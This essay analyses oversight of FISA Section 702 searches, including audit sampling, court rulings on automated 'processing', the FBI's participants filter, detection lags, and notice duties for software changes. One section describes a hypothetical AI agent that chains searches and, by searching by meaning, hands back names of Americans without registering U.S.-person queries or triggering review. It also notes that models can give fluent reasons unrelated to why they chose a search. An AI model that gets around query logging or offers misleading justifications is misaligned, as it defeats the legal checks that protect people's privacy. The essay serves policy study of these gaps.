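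Reviewers need a random sample of the searches that look harmless. Employees can't predict which searches will be picked at random, but they can plan around a fixed threshold. When only batches of 100 or more searches needed a lawyer's approval, for example, an employee could have avoided the lawyer by running 99. Software could also pick out unusual searches for review, though some would be false alarms.

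### The improper searches that reviewers found

Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division found the best-known abuses while still reviewing only samples. FBI employees had searched for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, members of Congress, and people suspected of taking part in the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol. One analyst ran a batch search on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. According to Anchorage Daily News' *FBI misused surveillance tool on Jan. 6 suspects, BLM arrestees and others* (2023), the analyst said the campaign was a target of foreign influence. The department concluded that none of these sets of searches met the legal standard. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes the FISC on another analyst, who ran 23,132 queries about Americans to look for foreign influence without any indication that it existed.

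In principle, sampling could easily find the large batches. A random 1% of all searches would have included about 190 of the donors. But the reviewers sampled by office and period, so they could find a batch only if they picked the right office and months.

The search for a single member of Congress is more worrying, because a random sample should rarely include any particular search. Reviewers found one such search, along with several involving government employees, and the FBI responded in March 2022 by introducing Deputy Director approval. If the reviewers were reading one search in ten, finding one suggests that about ten existed, though any number from one to more than fifty would fit the evidence.

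The FISC described the searches for protesters and donors in an April 2022 opinion, so the department had found the protest searches within about 22 months. It had found the Capitol searches within about 15 months of the attack. The public learned of the searches when the government released the opinion in May 2023, almost three years after the protest searches.

Outsiders are still waiting for more recent records. The Cato Institute sued in October 2024 for documents on violations between about June 2023 and August 2024, as the Cato Institute (2026) recounts. Reason's *Congress Should Be in No Rush To Renew FISA's Section 702* (2026) reported that the FBI had identified 39,650 pages that might be relevant and had released none by June 2026. It planned to release the first 128 in August. The government was also still withholding a critical FISC opinion in late October, according to Laperruque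 (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*

### What a reviewer can tell from a written reason

Compliance rates leave out searches that were never logged. Goitein (2026) raised this objection to the recent figures in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee for the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute that wants a warrant requirement. The FBI had not tracked or audited the searches it made with one of its tools. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) concludes that the reported improvement "cannot be taken at face value". That is right about the FBI's searches as a whole, but compliance did improve among the logged searches.

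A reported count of zero can be a warning sign. The FBI once reported that in three months it had run no searches about Americans solely to find evidence of a crime. In September 2021, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court said that this "strains credulity".

Reviewers of a logged search mostly compare the employee's stated reason with the lawyer's approval and with what the employee typed. This works well for finding typing errors and searches broader than the approved ones, which together made up 50 of the 68 failures in the full review. But it is poor at finding lies, because an employee who invents a plausible reason will produce an approval form and a log entry that match. The audits may therefore have found little deliberate abuse because staff are honest, or because reviewers can't detect it this way.

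When reviewers ask questions, the answers often come from the person under review. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, one analyst who ran 13 searches for people suspected of involvement in the Capitol attack later said she did not remember why she had chosen those names. The weekly reviews that began in 2024 make forgetting less of a problem, but they don't make false answers easier to spot.

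If reviewers examine a random fraction f of searches and recognise a violation with probability d when they see it, their chance of catching at least one of k violations is 1 − (1 − fd)^k. Under full review f is 1, so their chance of catching a single abuse is d. If someone reading the log detects one false reason in twenty, full review will miss 95% of one-off abuses by employees who lie well. If a reviewer who opens the case file and interviews the supervisor would detect half of them, examining a random tenth of the searches this way would catch as many as reading every log entry.

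These values of d are guesses, but they suggest a better use for the FBI's own auditors. The inspector general wants the auditors to stop duplicating the full review. They can look up records in the FBI's internal databases, which the Justice Department's reviewers cannot search. If the four auditors did nothing but review a tenth of the 2025 queries, or about 740, they could spend more than eight hours on each.

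## Which automated acts the law treats as a search

Reviewers can check only the searches that an agency records, and agencies have to record only what the law counts as a query. Software can scan every message in the Section 702 database without this counting as a query, as long as it shows nobody the results and does nothing with them. The FISC accepted this for the NSA in 2023 and for a CIA tool in 2024. The distinction works well for software that prepares data for a later search, but much less well for software that decides what to search for.

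### The three-part standard

The law defines a query as the use of terms to retrieve raw data. This makes the statute technology-neutral, because it regulates retrieval without naming the technology that performs it. The agencies' rules add conditions on a query's purpose, its factual basis and its terms, which must be narrow. The FBI may also search for evidence of a crime, though since 2024 it can rarely search for that reason alone.

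For the engineer in Ohio whose email to Istanbul is in the database, the purpose of a search might be to find out who supplies missile parts. The facts supporting it might be that the engineer's employer makes such parts and that the engineer has written to a surveillance target. A search for the engineer's email address would probably be narrow enough, but a search for the employer's name could return every message that mentions the company.

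An official has to make these judgements before seeing any results. Whether a search breaks the rules depends on the facts that supported it beforehand, regardless of whether it finds anything.

*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* infers from this that current AI systems probably can't make lawful queries on their own, because they would have to look at the protected data before they could give a reason for searching it. That seems too strong, since human analysts often take the reason for one search from the results of the last one, and a program could do the same. If it found the engineer's address in the Istanbul colleague's mail, it could record that and then search for the address. Language models can also write a fluent reason for almost any search, but that reason may have little to do with why the model chose the term, and a reviewer can't question or discipline a model the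 way they can an analyst.

The law requires agencies to record every U.S.-person term, meaning a search term that identifies an American. In October 2018 the FISC ruled against the FBI because its records did not separate these terms from the rest, according to an appeal ruling on FindLaw. The FBI's later safeguards, including lawyers' approval and full review, also depend on whether a term is labeled as a U.S.-person term. An automated search can therefore escape close checking if it does not count as a query, or if it counts as one but uses no U.S.-person term.

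### The NSA's exception for processing

In 2023 the NSA rewrote its rules to define "processing" as anything necessary to make raw data intelligible, and any action a machine initiates to identify, curate, label or organise it. ODNI's *Release of Documents Related to the 2023 FISA Section 702 Certifications* gives labelling and indexing as examples, and notes that analysts often can't search data until software has processed it.

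Under this definition, software is doing more than processing when it presents information for a person to inspect. The same is true when it produces information and makes "affirmative use" of it for an investigation, intelligence analysis or prevention, even if no person looks at it.

The NSA's rules exclude processing from the meaning of "query", although the statute contains no such exception. The FISC approved the rules in April 2023 because it saw retrieval as the essential part of a query. The court reasoned that the statute is meant to protect Americans from unreasonable intrusions, and that an intrusion happens when someone inspects or uses private information. Data that software has only made searchable is not inspected or used until a later query retrieves it.

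The court did not think it mattered whether a person or an algorithm inspected the messages. Its example was a program that puts an American on a no-fly list without any human involvement. Nobody has read that person's messages, but the program has used them, and the person can no longer board a plane.

The FISC applied the same reasoning to a classified NSA system that automatically builds smaller datasets out of the larger pool. The court found no meaningful intrusion because analysts still had to make an ordinary query to see anything in the smaller sets, which were also less likely to contain Americans' information. It also found the processing reasonable under the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, because the government's interest was strong and the intrusion slight. The court thought processing could even help protect privacy.

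The continuous scan for certain sentiments that Americans for Responsible Innovation warns about fits the definition of processing while it only attaches labels, but not when it sends an officer a list of matches. It is less clear whether the scan then becomes a query, because a query needs "terms", and an instruction to look for hostility toward the government is not obviously a term. The court concluded that automated acts that raise privacy concerns remain subject to the query rules and the rules protecting Americans' information. It would probably treat the list as the result of a query, but its public reasoning does not settle the point.

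The ruling is weakest where it treats processed data as inert. An index only lists words already in the messages, but a label can add information. If a model has compared thousands of messages and marked the engineer as a probable supporter of some group, that conclusion may not appear in any single email. An analyst who later retrieves the label has to justify only that one query. The rules cover how narrow the analyst's search terms were, but not how much private material the software went through to produce the answer.

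### The CIA's tool

A year later the court considered what it called "a new capability" at the CIA. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re DNI/AG 702(h) Certification 2024-A and Its Predecessor Certifications*, it was meant to help staff review large volumes of information efficiently, and most of the details are secret. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* reports that the tool mines Section 702 data as it arrives. Analysts must opt in to use it when making a query, and it returns only information related to that query's terms.

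In April 2024 the court held that mining the data was not a query, because the tool retrieves nothing until an analyst makes a query that follows the rules. ODNI (2024) describes the court's finding as a prediction that the CIA would likely use the tool lawfully.

The CIA's 2019 rules contained no exception for processing, but the court reached the same result by extending its reasoning about the NSA. The exception therefore no longer has to be in an agency's rules to apply, and someone who read only the CIA's query rules would not know it existed.

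What the tool does is a matter of guesswork, but *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* suggests that it resembles a search engine with a language model built in. An ordinary search engine keeps an index listing, for each word, the documents that contain it. The newer kind also uses a language model to turn each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the user's question in the same way, finds the documents whose numbers are closest, and ranks them. If the engineer's email mentioned "nozzle castings" but never used the word "missile", a search of the word index for missile parts would miss it, but a search by meaning might find it.

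The article bases this inference on heavily redacted text. The CIA's tool processes data in advance and returns nothing until someone asks, as a search engine does. Leaked NSA training slides and redacted government reports describe similar functions, and the press has reported large investments in language models.

The comparison with a search engine is convincing, but the part about language models is weaker, because older software that picks out names or sorts messages by topic would fit the court's description equally well. The court also approved the tool more than a year before the Pentagon's $200 million contracts with AI companies in July 2025. Whatever the CIA had in 2024, agencies now have much better models to choose from. In May 2026 the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, announced deals with eight companies to run their AI on its classified networks, according to Just Security's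 *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*.

### Human observability

The FISC did not explain in detail why a machine's examination of a message intrudes less than a person's. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* offers a reason, which it calls "human observability". Under this test, an automated act needs closer legal scrutiny if the act itself makes private information observable to people outside the system, but raises no legal concern while the information stays inside.

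The legal scholar Orin Kerr reads the Supreme Court's cases as saying that a search occurs when a person can observe something private. Kerr leaves AI queries out of his theory because nobody can see how the models work. The article argues that this doesn't matter, because the law can regulate a model's inputs and outputs without considering what happens inside it.

Many legal scholars go further and hold that a computer can't invade anyone's privacy unless a human eventually learns something. The article rejects this because of cases like the no-fly list. Automated systems already trade shares and remove social media posts without a person deciding each case, and an intelligence system could act on people in the same way. "Observable" therefore has to include effects as well as words on a screen. Someone who can't board a plane can observe the result, even if no official reads the messages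 that led to it.

This reading of the two rulings is probably right. But the article's conclusion that human analysts must remain the only ones who start Section 702 searches goes beyond what the court decided. The court required an automated query to meet the same standard as any other query. It did not rule that software could never meet that standard, and it did not decide how automation would affect whether a query is reasonable under the Fourth Amendment.

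The test also provides no way to tell how serious each kind of output is. A model's estimate of the engineer's political loyalties, drawn from years of correspondence, is far more intrusive than the engineer's email, even though an analyst may get the estimate without opening a single message. The test brings both under the law because both count as observable.

### Searching without a name

The main objection to this approach is that a language model can find particular Americans without anyone searching for them. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* gives the example of an analyst who asks who is organising a protest. A model could pick out someone whose messages never contain the word "protest", even though nobody entered that person's name or email address. The model could also write and refine its own search terms. The article concludes that a model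 can get around the limits on searching for specific Americans by going through the messages of all of them.

The court's reasoning resolves part of this. A model that shows the analyst the organiser's name has retrieved information for a person to inspect, which is more than processing. The analyst's question would need a foreign intelligence purpose and supporting facts, so a question about an ordinary domestic protest should fail.

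But the question contains no U.S.-person term. At the FBI it would look like a search about foreigners, which needs no written reason and is not subject to the full review. This is the strongest form of the objection because it doesn't require anyone to break or misread the rules. It also fits how people naturally use a language model, by asking questions in ordinary words.

Just Security describes a similar problem with masking, the practice of replacing an American's name in an intelligence report with a label such as "USP1". A reader who wants the name has to request it from the agency that wrote the report, and the agency records the request and its decision. A model with access to enough reports might work out the name from the surrounding details, leaving no obvious trace. In similar work outside government, researchers have used language-model agents to match anonymous accounts to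 LinkedIn profiles and to identify some participants in a set of interviews from which the publishers had removed identifying details. The definition of a query wouldn't cover this kind of inference, because it applies only to raw data, and a masked report is a finished product.

The time limit on keeping data could weaken too. Agencies are generally supposed to delete Americans' information after five years, unless a senior official finds in writing that it serves a foreign intelligence need. A model could draft those findings in bulk. The official would still have to sign them, but signing ten thousand would be a much weaker check than signing ten.

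The technology makes all this possible, but Just Security does not show that any agency has done it. How much the FISC knows is also uncertain. In spring 2026, former officials urged Congress in Just Security's *Claude and the Constitution* to ask whether the government had given the court a full description of every AI system in the Section 702 programme.

### Whether each query is a separate search

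Two sets of federal judges disagree about how the Constitution applies to a query. The disagreement involves the case of Hasbajrami, a permanent resident whom officers arrested in September 2011 as he was boarding a flight to Turkey on the way to Pakistan. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists and received a 15-year sentence. The government revealed only later that some of its evidence came from Section 702 surveillance. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement for Certain FISA 702* (2026) describes what followed.

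In 2019 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that the government could lawfully collect an American's messages to a foreign target without a warrant. But the judges favoured treating a later query of those messages as "a separate Fourth Amendment event" that had to be reasonable in its own right. They compared this to the rule that police who lawfully seize a suspect's phone during an arrest still need a warrant to search it. They were also concerned that, with a database so large, the programme would begin to look like a dragnet if agents could look up anyone in it at any time. A query also lets officials gather wide-ranging information about a particular American, whom the law forbids them to target directly.

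The FISC disagrees. It held in 2022 and 2024 that queries do not need separate constitutional review because the rules for the whole programme already make them reasonable. Those rules require agencies to target only foreigners abroad, delete or mask irrelevant information about Americans, and have a proper purpose for each query. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* sides with the FISC because a phone may contain someone's whole life, while the Section 702 database contains only what that person wrote to foreign intelligence targets. This is a good argument about the database on its own, but it is less persuasive if a model can combine the database with location records, browsing histories and other files.

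The Second Circuit sent the case back to the trial court, which ruled in February 2025 that a query using a U.S.-person term generally requires a warrant. The court did not apply the recognised exception for foreign intelligence, because the agents had searched over many months and the government had not explained how getting a warrant would have delayed them. Hasbajrami still lost, because the agents had followed court-approved rules in good faith. A second appeal was pending in March 2026. The Congressional Research Service expects the FISC's position to keep governing the programme even if he wins, though courts in the Second Circuit could exclude evidence from warrantless searches.

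The disagreement affects how much the number of automated searches matters. On the Second Circuit's view, each search that software makes about an American needs its own justification, so forty searches need forty justifications. On the FISC's view, legality depends mainly on the surveillance programme's rules, and it matters less where one query ends and the next begins.

A warrant requirement that applied only to U.S.-person terms would miss searches by meaning, as the current rules do, because those searches don't use such terms. Three bills introduced in the current Congress would instead require a warrant for access to Americans' information. Depending on the wording, that requirement could cover a search by meaning.

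### Data that no court reviews

The definition of a query applies only to Section 702 data. The NSA also collects communications abroad under Executive Order 12333, a presidential order that allows bulk collection without a specific target. In one such programme, it recorded almost every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. No court supervises this kind of collection. According to Just Security, the FBI has no specific query rules to follow when it searches this data for Americans, only a general duty to have a "valid purpose" and obey the law.

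Agencies also buy records of people's locations, browsing and purchases, which phone apps and websites collect and brokers sell. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of location records. The Court extended this to shorter periods in *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026). The government maintains that these rulings apply only when it compels a company to produce data, and that it may buy the same kind of data from a willing seller without a warrant, court order or subpoena.

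The scale of these purchases is hard to establish because the Defense Department has not revealed how much data it buys. Just Security cites press reports that US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads, and that several branches of the military bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day. According to EPIC (2024), a privacy research group, an official report found that the intelligence director's office did not know how much data the agencies were buying, what types it included or what they did with it. The agencies had no common rules for the purchases and no shared reading of *Carpenter*.

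Under a 2024 policy, sensitive purchased data should get stronger protection, but each agency decides which data is sensitive and which safeguards to use. Internal rules can still be strict. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in January 2021 that it had approved staff searches of Americans' location data only five times in two and a half years. But no law required a judge to review those approvals, and no court checks the number.

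Language models make this gap more serious because they are good at combining records that reveal little separately. Earlier software mostly joined datasets through a shared name or phone number. A model can also connect an anonymous post to a person by its style and content. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, warned in a court filing that AI could enable practices that arguably comply with laws written before AI existed but still conflict with Americans' rights. The filing was part of the company's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the use of its models.

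### One request to an AI agent

Suppose an FBI analyst asks an AI agent, a program that can plan and carry out a series of steps, for "everyone linked to this group". The group is a foreign network that buys missile parts, and the Istanbul colleague belongs to it. Current models could carry out each step in this invented example.

Software has labelled new messages by topic overnight. The agent searches the Section 702 data for the group's name and gets 600 messages. It extracts 40 email addresses from them, six of which belong to Americans, including the engineer in Ohio. It searches for all 40 addresses, then checks purchased location data for phones that have been near the group's offices. Finally, it ranks what it has found and gives the analyst a list of 25 people, four of them American.

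The number of queries depends on how the agent works and how the FBI interprets its rules.

| Treatment of the request | Queries | Counted as U.S.-person queries | Who gives the reasons | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole run is one query | 1 | 0 | The analyst, if anyone | The group's name |
| Each address is a separate query | 41 | 6 | The analyst or the agent, with a lawyer approving six | 41 terms, six with written reasons |
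| The addresses go through the batch tool | 41 | 40 | One shared reason, approved by a lawyer | 41 terms, 40 with the shared reason |
| The agent searches by meaning and uses no addresses | 1 | 0 | The analyst, if anyone | The analyst's question |

The 40 in the third row comes from the FBI's counting rule, under which one American in a batch makes every term a U.S.-person query. None of the totals includes the overnight labelling, which is processing, or the check of location data, which isn't Section 702 data. The final ranking probably isn't counted either, because the FBI's *Section 702 Querying Procedures* (2025) exclude sorting a query's results by features such as date and time. The boundary between sorting and searching is already in dispute, since the FISC found a problem with filtering tools in March 2026 (Savage and Barnes, 2026).

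For an agent that searches address by address, 41 seems the best count. The agent retrieved messages and used them to choose its next searches, which looks like affirmative use for intelligence analysis. It should therefore have stopped before searching for the six Americans, given a reason for each and waited for a lawyer. The government could argue for the lower count by treating the agent's whole run as one action, since in 2023 the FISC described everything from choosing terms to retrieving information as a single action. The court's published reasoning does not cover a program that makes one search after another.

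The last row is more troubling because the FBI would not need a strained reading of the law. An agent that searched by meaning could give the analyst the same 25 names without adding to the FBI's published count of U.S.-person queries. The Justice Department's full review would not cover the request, and a sample might include it only by chance. A reviewer who did find it would see a reasonable question about a foreign network, with no sign that the answer named an engineer in Ohio.

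Counting the Americans in the answer instead of the search terms would give four in every row. This would be harder because the FBI would have to work out the nationality of everyone on the list, which could mean looking more closely at people it would otherwise have ignored. For an easier but partial count, the agent could log every message it retrieved and flag any address the FBI already knew to be American.

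## How long system changes run before anyone reviews them

Reviewers have to know that a new tool exists before they can decide whether it makes queries. In the cases with public dates, agencies changed how their systems searched, kept or reported on data, and the responsible court or inspector found out between three months and ten years later. Existing law covered most of these changes from the start, but nobody had asked whether it did.

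### Rules that don't name a technology

The statutory rules on queries date from 2018 and do not mention search boxes, menus or language models. Legislators have good reason to avoid naming specific technologies, because technical details go out of date quickly. The original FISA of 1978 treated messages sent by wire differently from those sent by radio. In 2007 Mike McConnell, then director of national intelligence, told Congress that long-distance calls had since moved from satellites to cables, so the law now required court orders for foreigners' calls that merely crossed the United States. Critics replied that cables already carried many international calls in 1978, but the old wording had still become awkward to apply.

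When the law and court-approved rules are worded neutrally, engineers can add a menu to a search tool without changing either, so nothing prompts a lawyer to look. Officials who amend the rules for searching or storing data must send the amendment to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews it as it would new rules. The statute has no matching requirement for software changes. A new function can therefore run until somebody notices an error, as happened at the NSA, which until 2009 used an automated list to check Americans' phone records against thousands of unapproved numbers.

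### The FBI's participants filter

The FBI's "advanced filter function" let a user choose a case file or a target's account using a drop-down menu or search bar. The user then saw a list of "participants", the people who had communicated with the target, and could select one to read the messages. The menu also showed how often each participant appeared. If the Istanbul colleague were a target, the engineer in Ohio would be on the list, and an agent could open the engineer's email without typing the engineer's name.

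Justice Department overseers learned of the tool in August 2024, according to the Brennan Center. The court mentioned it in a footnote to a ruling that September and ordered the government to report whether using it involved queries. On 7 February 2025 the department's National Security Division answered that it did. Selecting a participant ran a new search of raw data, with that person's account as the search term, rather than only sorting earlier results. The FBI switched the tool off on the division's instructions, and the court was told by letter on 10 March, eight days before its next yearly ruling.

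The lawyers therefore took at least five months after learning of a menu to decide what it did. There is no public information on how long the menu had run before they learned of it.

The division could not audit the past searches either. It told the court that it lacked access to the historical data needed to check whether they had followed the rules, and that it was working with the FBI to find out what records existed. The Brennan Center calls the true number of U.S.-person queries in 2024 "likely unknowable". The court's opinion is slightly less definite, leaving open the possibility that the FBI kept useful records. It also gives no figure for how many of the selected participants were Americans. Still, the published count of 5,518 for 2024 is too low by an unknown amount, and the 2025 count may also omit a few months of searches.

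This happened because the FBI apparently attached its safeguards, such as the written reason and the lawyer's approval, to its ordinary search form, and the filter reached the same data without going through that form.

### What is known about the March 2026 ruling

The court's next yearly ruling, of 17 March 2026, also concerned filters. It is still classified, and EPIC sued in November for its release. The account below relies on officials' talking points, unnamed sources and critics of the programme, so it is much less certain than the account of the 2025 opinion.

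The judge approved another year of surveillance but objected to filtering tools that the FBI, the NSA and other agencies use on raw data, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse*. According to the New York Times, the court held that a search about a foreign target becomes a U.S.-person query when an analyst narrows the results to one American's messages, and it told the agencies to re-engineer their tools accordingly. Nextgov/FCW had not confirmed the Times report.

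If that is accurate, the 2026 ruling goes further than the 2025 opinion. The 2025 filter ran a fresh search of raw data each time a user selected a name, while the newer finding could cover a filter that only hides some results already on the screen. Such a finding would fit badly with the FBI's written rules, which exclude sorting from the definition of a query, and would bring an ordinary software feature under the strictest controls.

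Accounts differ on how serious the problem was. The talking points describe a "proposed approach" to certain technical capabilities that "could present deficiencies", which sounds like a plan not yet carried out. In a letter to Senate colleagues, Wyden (2026) wrote that the court had "found major compliance problems". The Brennan Center, relying on press reports, says the FBI was already using a second filter, apparently with the Justice Department's approval, and that the NSA and CIA had similar ones. These accounts are compatible if the government showed the court tools already in use and proposed how the rules should treat them.

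If the Justice Department's lawyers approved the second filter after shutting down the first, they knew about the tool but disagreed with the court about what was legal. Only earlier notice to the court, rather than to the department, would have prevented that disagreement.

The government had until 16 April to appeal or fix the problem, which matches the 30 days the statute allowed to correct a deficiency. It chose to appeal, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ to appeal intelligence court ruling over use of spying power* (2026), which relied on one unnamed person. The result of the appeal is not public, and neither is whether the agencies have changed the tools.

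### Deletion errors, alerts and borrowed search terms

The 2025 opinion also describes several changes unrelated to menus. In November 2020, a coding error in an FBI software update stopped the automatic deletion of emails and chats without attachments. The FBI kept 72,391,011 items too long, some collected under Section 702 and some under individual FISA orders. The court knew about the error by September 2024, so it may have gone unreported for almost four years.

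The total overstates the harm, because FBI staff opened only 130,514 of the items after the deletion date, or about one in 555, and shared information from them 193 times. The FBI then deleted all but 380 items, which it was holding for litigation or until it had recalled the reports that used them. It could give these figures because it could trace who had opened each item.

The FBI could not do the same for its automated alerts, which put labels on stored messages. Its deletion software could treat any labelled message as one that a person had reviewed, and so keep it for longer. One alert labelled messages as empty to help staff manage their work. Some weren't empty, because an email with no text in its body still has information in its header, and the software misread some chats after service providers changed their formats. The FBI had switched this alert off by 22 October 2024. It does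 not know how much data it kept as a result, because it can't distinguish labels applied by software from those applied by people. The court thought the amount was probably limited.

One function tidied up a work queue and the other deleted old data, and the breach came from how they interacted. Neither looked dangerous alone, and a lawyer who had reviewed only one of them might well have approved it.

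One NSA system kept running after the court found out about it. It can search Section 702 data using identifiers, such as email addresses, that the NSA chose for surveillance under Executive Order 12333. That order defines foreign intelligence more broadly than FISA does, and the NSA did not confirm that each search met the Section 702 standard.

In September 2024 the court called the government's answers so far "insufficient" and asked whether the NSA could suspend these searches. The government replied that suspending them would significantly degrade the NSA's intelligence reports. In December it said the searches were compliant because internal policies keep the NSA's use of the order within FISA's narrower definition. The court was not fully persuaded, but it approved the yearly certifications in March 2025 and gave the government until 1 May to explain how those policies satisfied all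 three parts of the query standard. After months of correspondence, the court also still had to ask the basic question of whether the system could treat an American's identifier as one chosen under the order.

The shortest lag involved a system for reporting mistakes. The NSA has five business days to report when a target turns out to be American or inside the United States. On 27 August 2024 it began moving these reports to new software. There were 63 late reports in the three months to August and 889 in the next three. The government told the court about the problem on 19 November, 12 weeks after the move began. The error surfaced quickly because the reports had a deadline and anyone could count the late ones, but no similar count would have revealed that a menu was making queries.

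### Canada and Britain

In the best-known Canadian and British cases, judges approved warrants for years without knowing what happened to the data afterwards.

The Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) set up an Operational Data Analysis Centre in 2006. Under its warrants, CSIS collected the contents of communications along with associated data, such as who had called whom and when. It kept the associated data for analysis even when the data concerned people who posed no threat. The Federal Court, which issued the warrants, learned of the centre only in early 2016, when the committee that reviewed CSIS described it in an annual report. That October, Justice Simon Noël ruled that CSIS had no legal power to keep this data and had breached its duty of candour to the court. CSIS then cut off access to the data.

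The 1984 Canadian statute allowed CSIS to collect information only as far as "strictly necessary". That wording doesn't mention any technology, and Noël could still apply it to a data centre that its drafters could hardly have imagined. He also thought the Act was becoming outdated. In 2019 Parliament added detailed rules for datasets, which require CSIS to get a judge's authorisation to keep a dataset that is mainly about Canadians.

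MI5, Britain's domestic security service, could not be sure that it was deleting intercepted data on time, or controlling copies of it, in one part of its computer systems. British law makes such safeguards a condition of interception warrants. MI5 reported the problem in February 2019 to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the senior judge who oversees inspections and warrant approvals. The commissioner, Adrian Fulford, concluded in April that MI5 had undoubtedly handled data unlawfully. In January 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the intelligence services, found serious failings going back to late 2014 that MI5 had not disclosed when it applied for warrants, but it did not quash the warrants.

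Regular inspections of MI5 had missed the problem, although people inside the service had recognised the risks well before 2019. An inspector with more technical skill might have found it sooner, but any inspector would have known about it sooner if MI5 had disclosed it.

### The lags side by side

| Change | Began | Court or reviewer learned | Corrected | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI participants filter | Not public | August 2024 | By March 2025 | By September 2025 |
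| FBI "empty message" alert | Not public | By September 2024 | By October 2024; past effects unknown | By September 2025 |
| FBI deletion error | November 2020 | By September 2024 | Nearly all items deleted by December 2024 | By September 2025 |
| NSA searches with 12333 identifiers | Not public | By September 2024 | Unresolved in March 2025 | By September 2025 |
| NSA late reports | August 2024 | November 2024 | Unresolved in March 2025 | By September 2025 |
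| Filters at several agencies | Not public | By March 2026 | Under appeal in April 2026 | Press reports only, from April 2026 |
| CSIS data centre | 2006 | Early 2016 | Late 2016 | 2016 |
| MI5 data handling | By late 2014 | February 2019 | From April 2019 | May 2019 |

ODNI released the court's March opinion on September 12, 2025, 178 days after the court issued it (ODNI, 2025). The legal limit for releasing significant opinions is 180 days, according to The American Prospect.

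The table includes only changes that have been found, so it can't show how long a typical change goes unnoticed. Some that nobody has found yet may have run for longer.

Even with yearly reviews, lags of several years are unsurprising if each review is likely to miss the change. Suppose reviews take place every T months, a change happens at a random time between two of them, and each review has a chance p of spotting it. On average, the first review comes T/2 months after the change and it takes 1/p reviews to spot it, so the expected lag is T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2). With yearly reviews, the lag averages six months if every review spots the change. If each review has a one-in-five chance of spotting it, the lag averages 54 months, about as long as MI5's.

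In that last case, moving from yearly to quarterly reviews would cut the average to 13.5 months. Keeping yearly reviews but telling reviewers exactly what had changed, so that they always spotted it, would cut it to six months. Telling reviewers about changes can therefore help more than inspecting more often, and it probably costs less. Real reviewers will do worse than the model because someone who misses a problem once tends to miss it again for the same reason.

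### Whether the wording is to blame

The participants filter is good evidence for technology-neutral drafting. Nobody in Congress had thought about drop-down menus, but when the Justice Department's lawyers examined the filter, they found that the definition of a query covered it. A law that listed search boxes and batch tools would have let the FBI argue that using a menu was not a query. A list would also reveal which tools the agencies use.

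The weakness is that agency staff interpret the definition of "query" before the court does. An engineer decides that a feature only displays results, perhaps an agency lawyer agrees, and the court hears about it a year later or not at all. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center wants Congress to redefine "query" to cover any search meant to find or open Americans' information, "no matter where it lives or how it's retrieved". This would settle much of the argument about filters in the agencies' own databases and could cover purchased data too. But a court could still be unaware that an agency had installed a new filter. Goitein acknowledged to The American Prospect that it was still unclear how analysts use the existing filters to pick out particular Americans, and a broader definition would not make this clearer to outsiders.

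Congress could keep the neutral definition and add an equally neutral reporting duty. Agencies would have to report any software change that affects how they select, display, share or delete raw data, whether or not they think the change creates a query.

### Notice before deployment

The FISC already gets some notice of this kind, because its rules of procedure require the government to explain a new surveillance or search technique before asking for permission to use it. The court examined the CIA's data-mining tool in 2024, for example. But in such cases the government has recognised that it needs to ask the court. The FBI apparently saw its filter as a convenience, so it probably would not have reported the filter under a duty that covered only legally novel tools.

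The court's orders also require the NSA to promptly report any change to its rule that a human analyst reviews Section 702 information before it leaves the agency. The government must explain certain changes to how it shares material about child exploitation before making them. The FBI has promised to tell the court before turning the participants filter back on and to explain how it will follow the query rules. Notice before deployment is thus normal for features that have already caused trouble or attracted a judge's attention.

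Governments also consider advance notice reasonable when they need the information themselves. A 2024 law, for example, lets Britain require telecommunications companies to give notice before making technical changes that might interfere with surveillance.

A general duty to report changes would produce many notices. Suppose an agency makes 500 relevant changes a year, a reviewer needs an hour to screen each one, and one in ten needs three working days of study. That comes to 1,700 hours a year, slightly more than one full-time reviewer. Even with ten times as many changes, the cost would be modest for an intelligence agency, though reviewers who can read code are harder to hire than those who can read query logs.

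A better objection is that an agency that discovers a plot may need a new tool that afternoon. A possible compromise is to follow the court's existing orders, which let the NSA begin certain kinds of collection and send a description within ten days. A similar exception for urgent software changes would still have brought the participants filter before a judge much sooner.

Notice would have helped most with deliberate changes, such as the Canadian data centre, the FBI's filters and the NSA's borrowed identifiers. It would not have caught the deletion error, because the FBI didn't know its update contained one. This limit matters more with AI, because if an agency replaces one language model with another, the new model may retrieve different people's messages even though every menu looks the same, and the engineers may not be able to predict how its results will differ. A useful notice would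 have to describe the change and include test results from both models on the same questions.

### Logs, expiry dates and legislatures

Mandatory logging would not have revealed the filter any earlier, but it would have let the Justice Department check past searches once it knew about the filter. The statute already required a record of every U.S.-person search term, so the logging was probably in the wrong place. An agency that logs what people type into a form will miss every tool that doesn't use the form. If the database itself recorded each message it released, who received it and through which program, it would almost certainly record a new tool's activity too. The alert case shows that the log should also record whether a person or a program acted.

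Logs can also create a privacy problem. The FBI monitors what its staff do on their computers, and believes these records probably contain some raw Section 702 data. It also had not given the required training to people with access to the records, and the court ordered a report on why. Fuller logs would need stricter control over who can read them.

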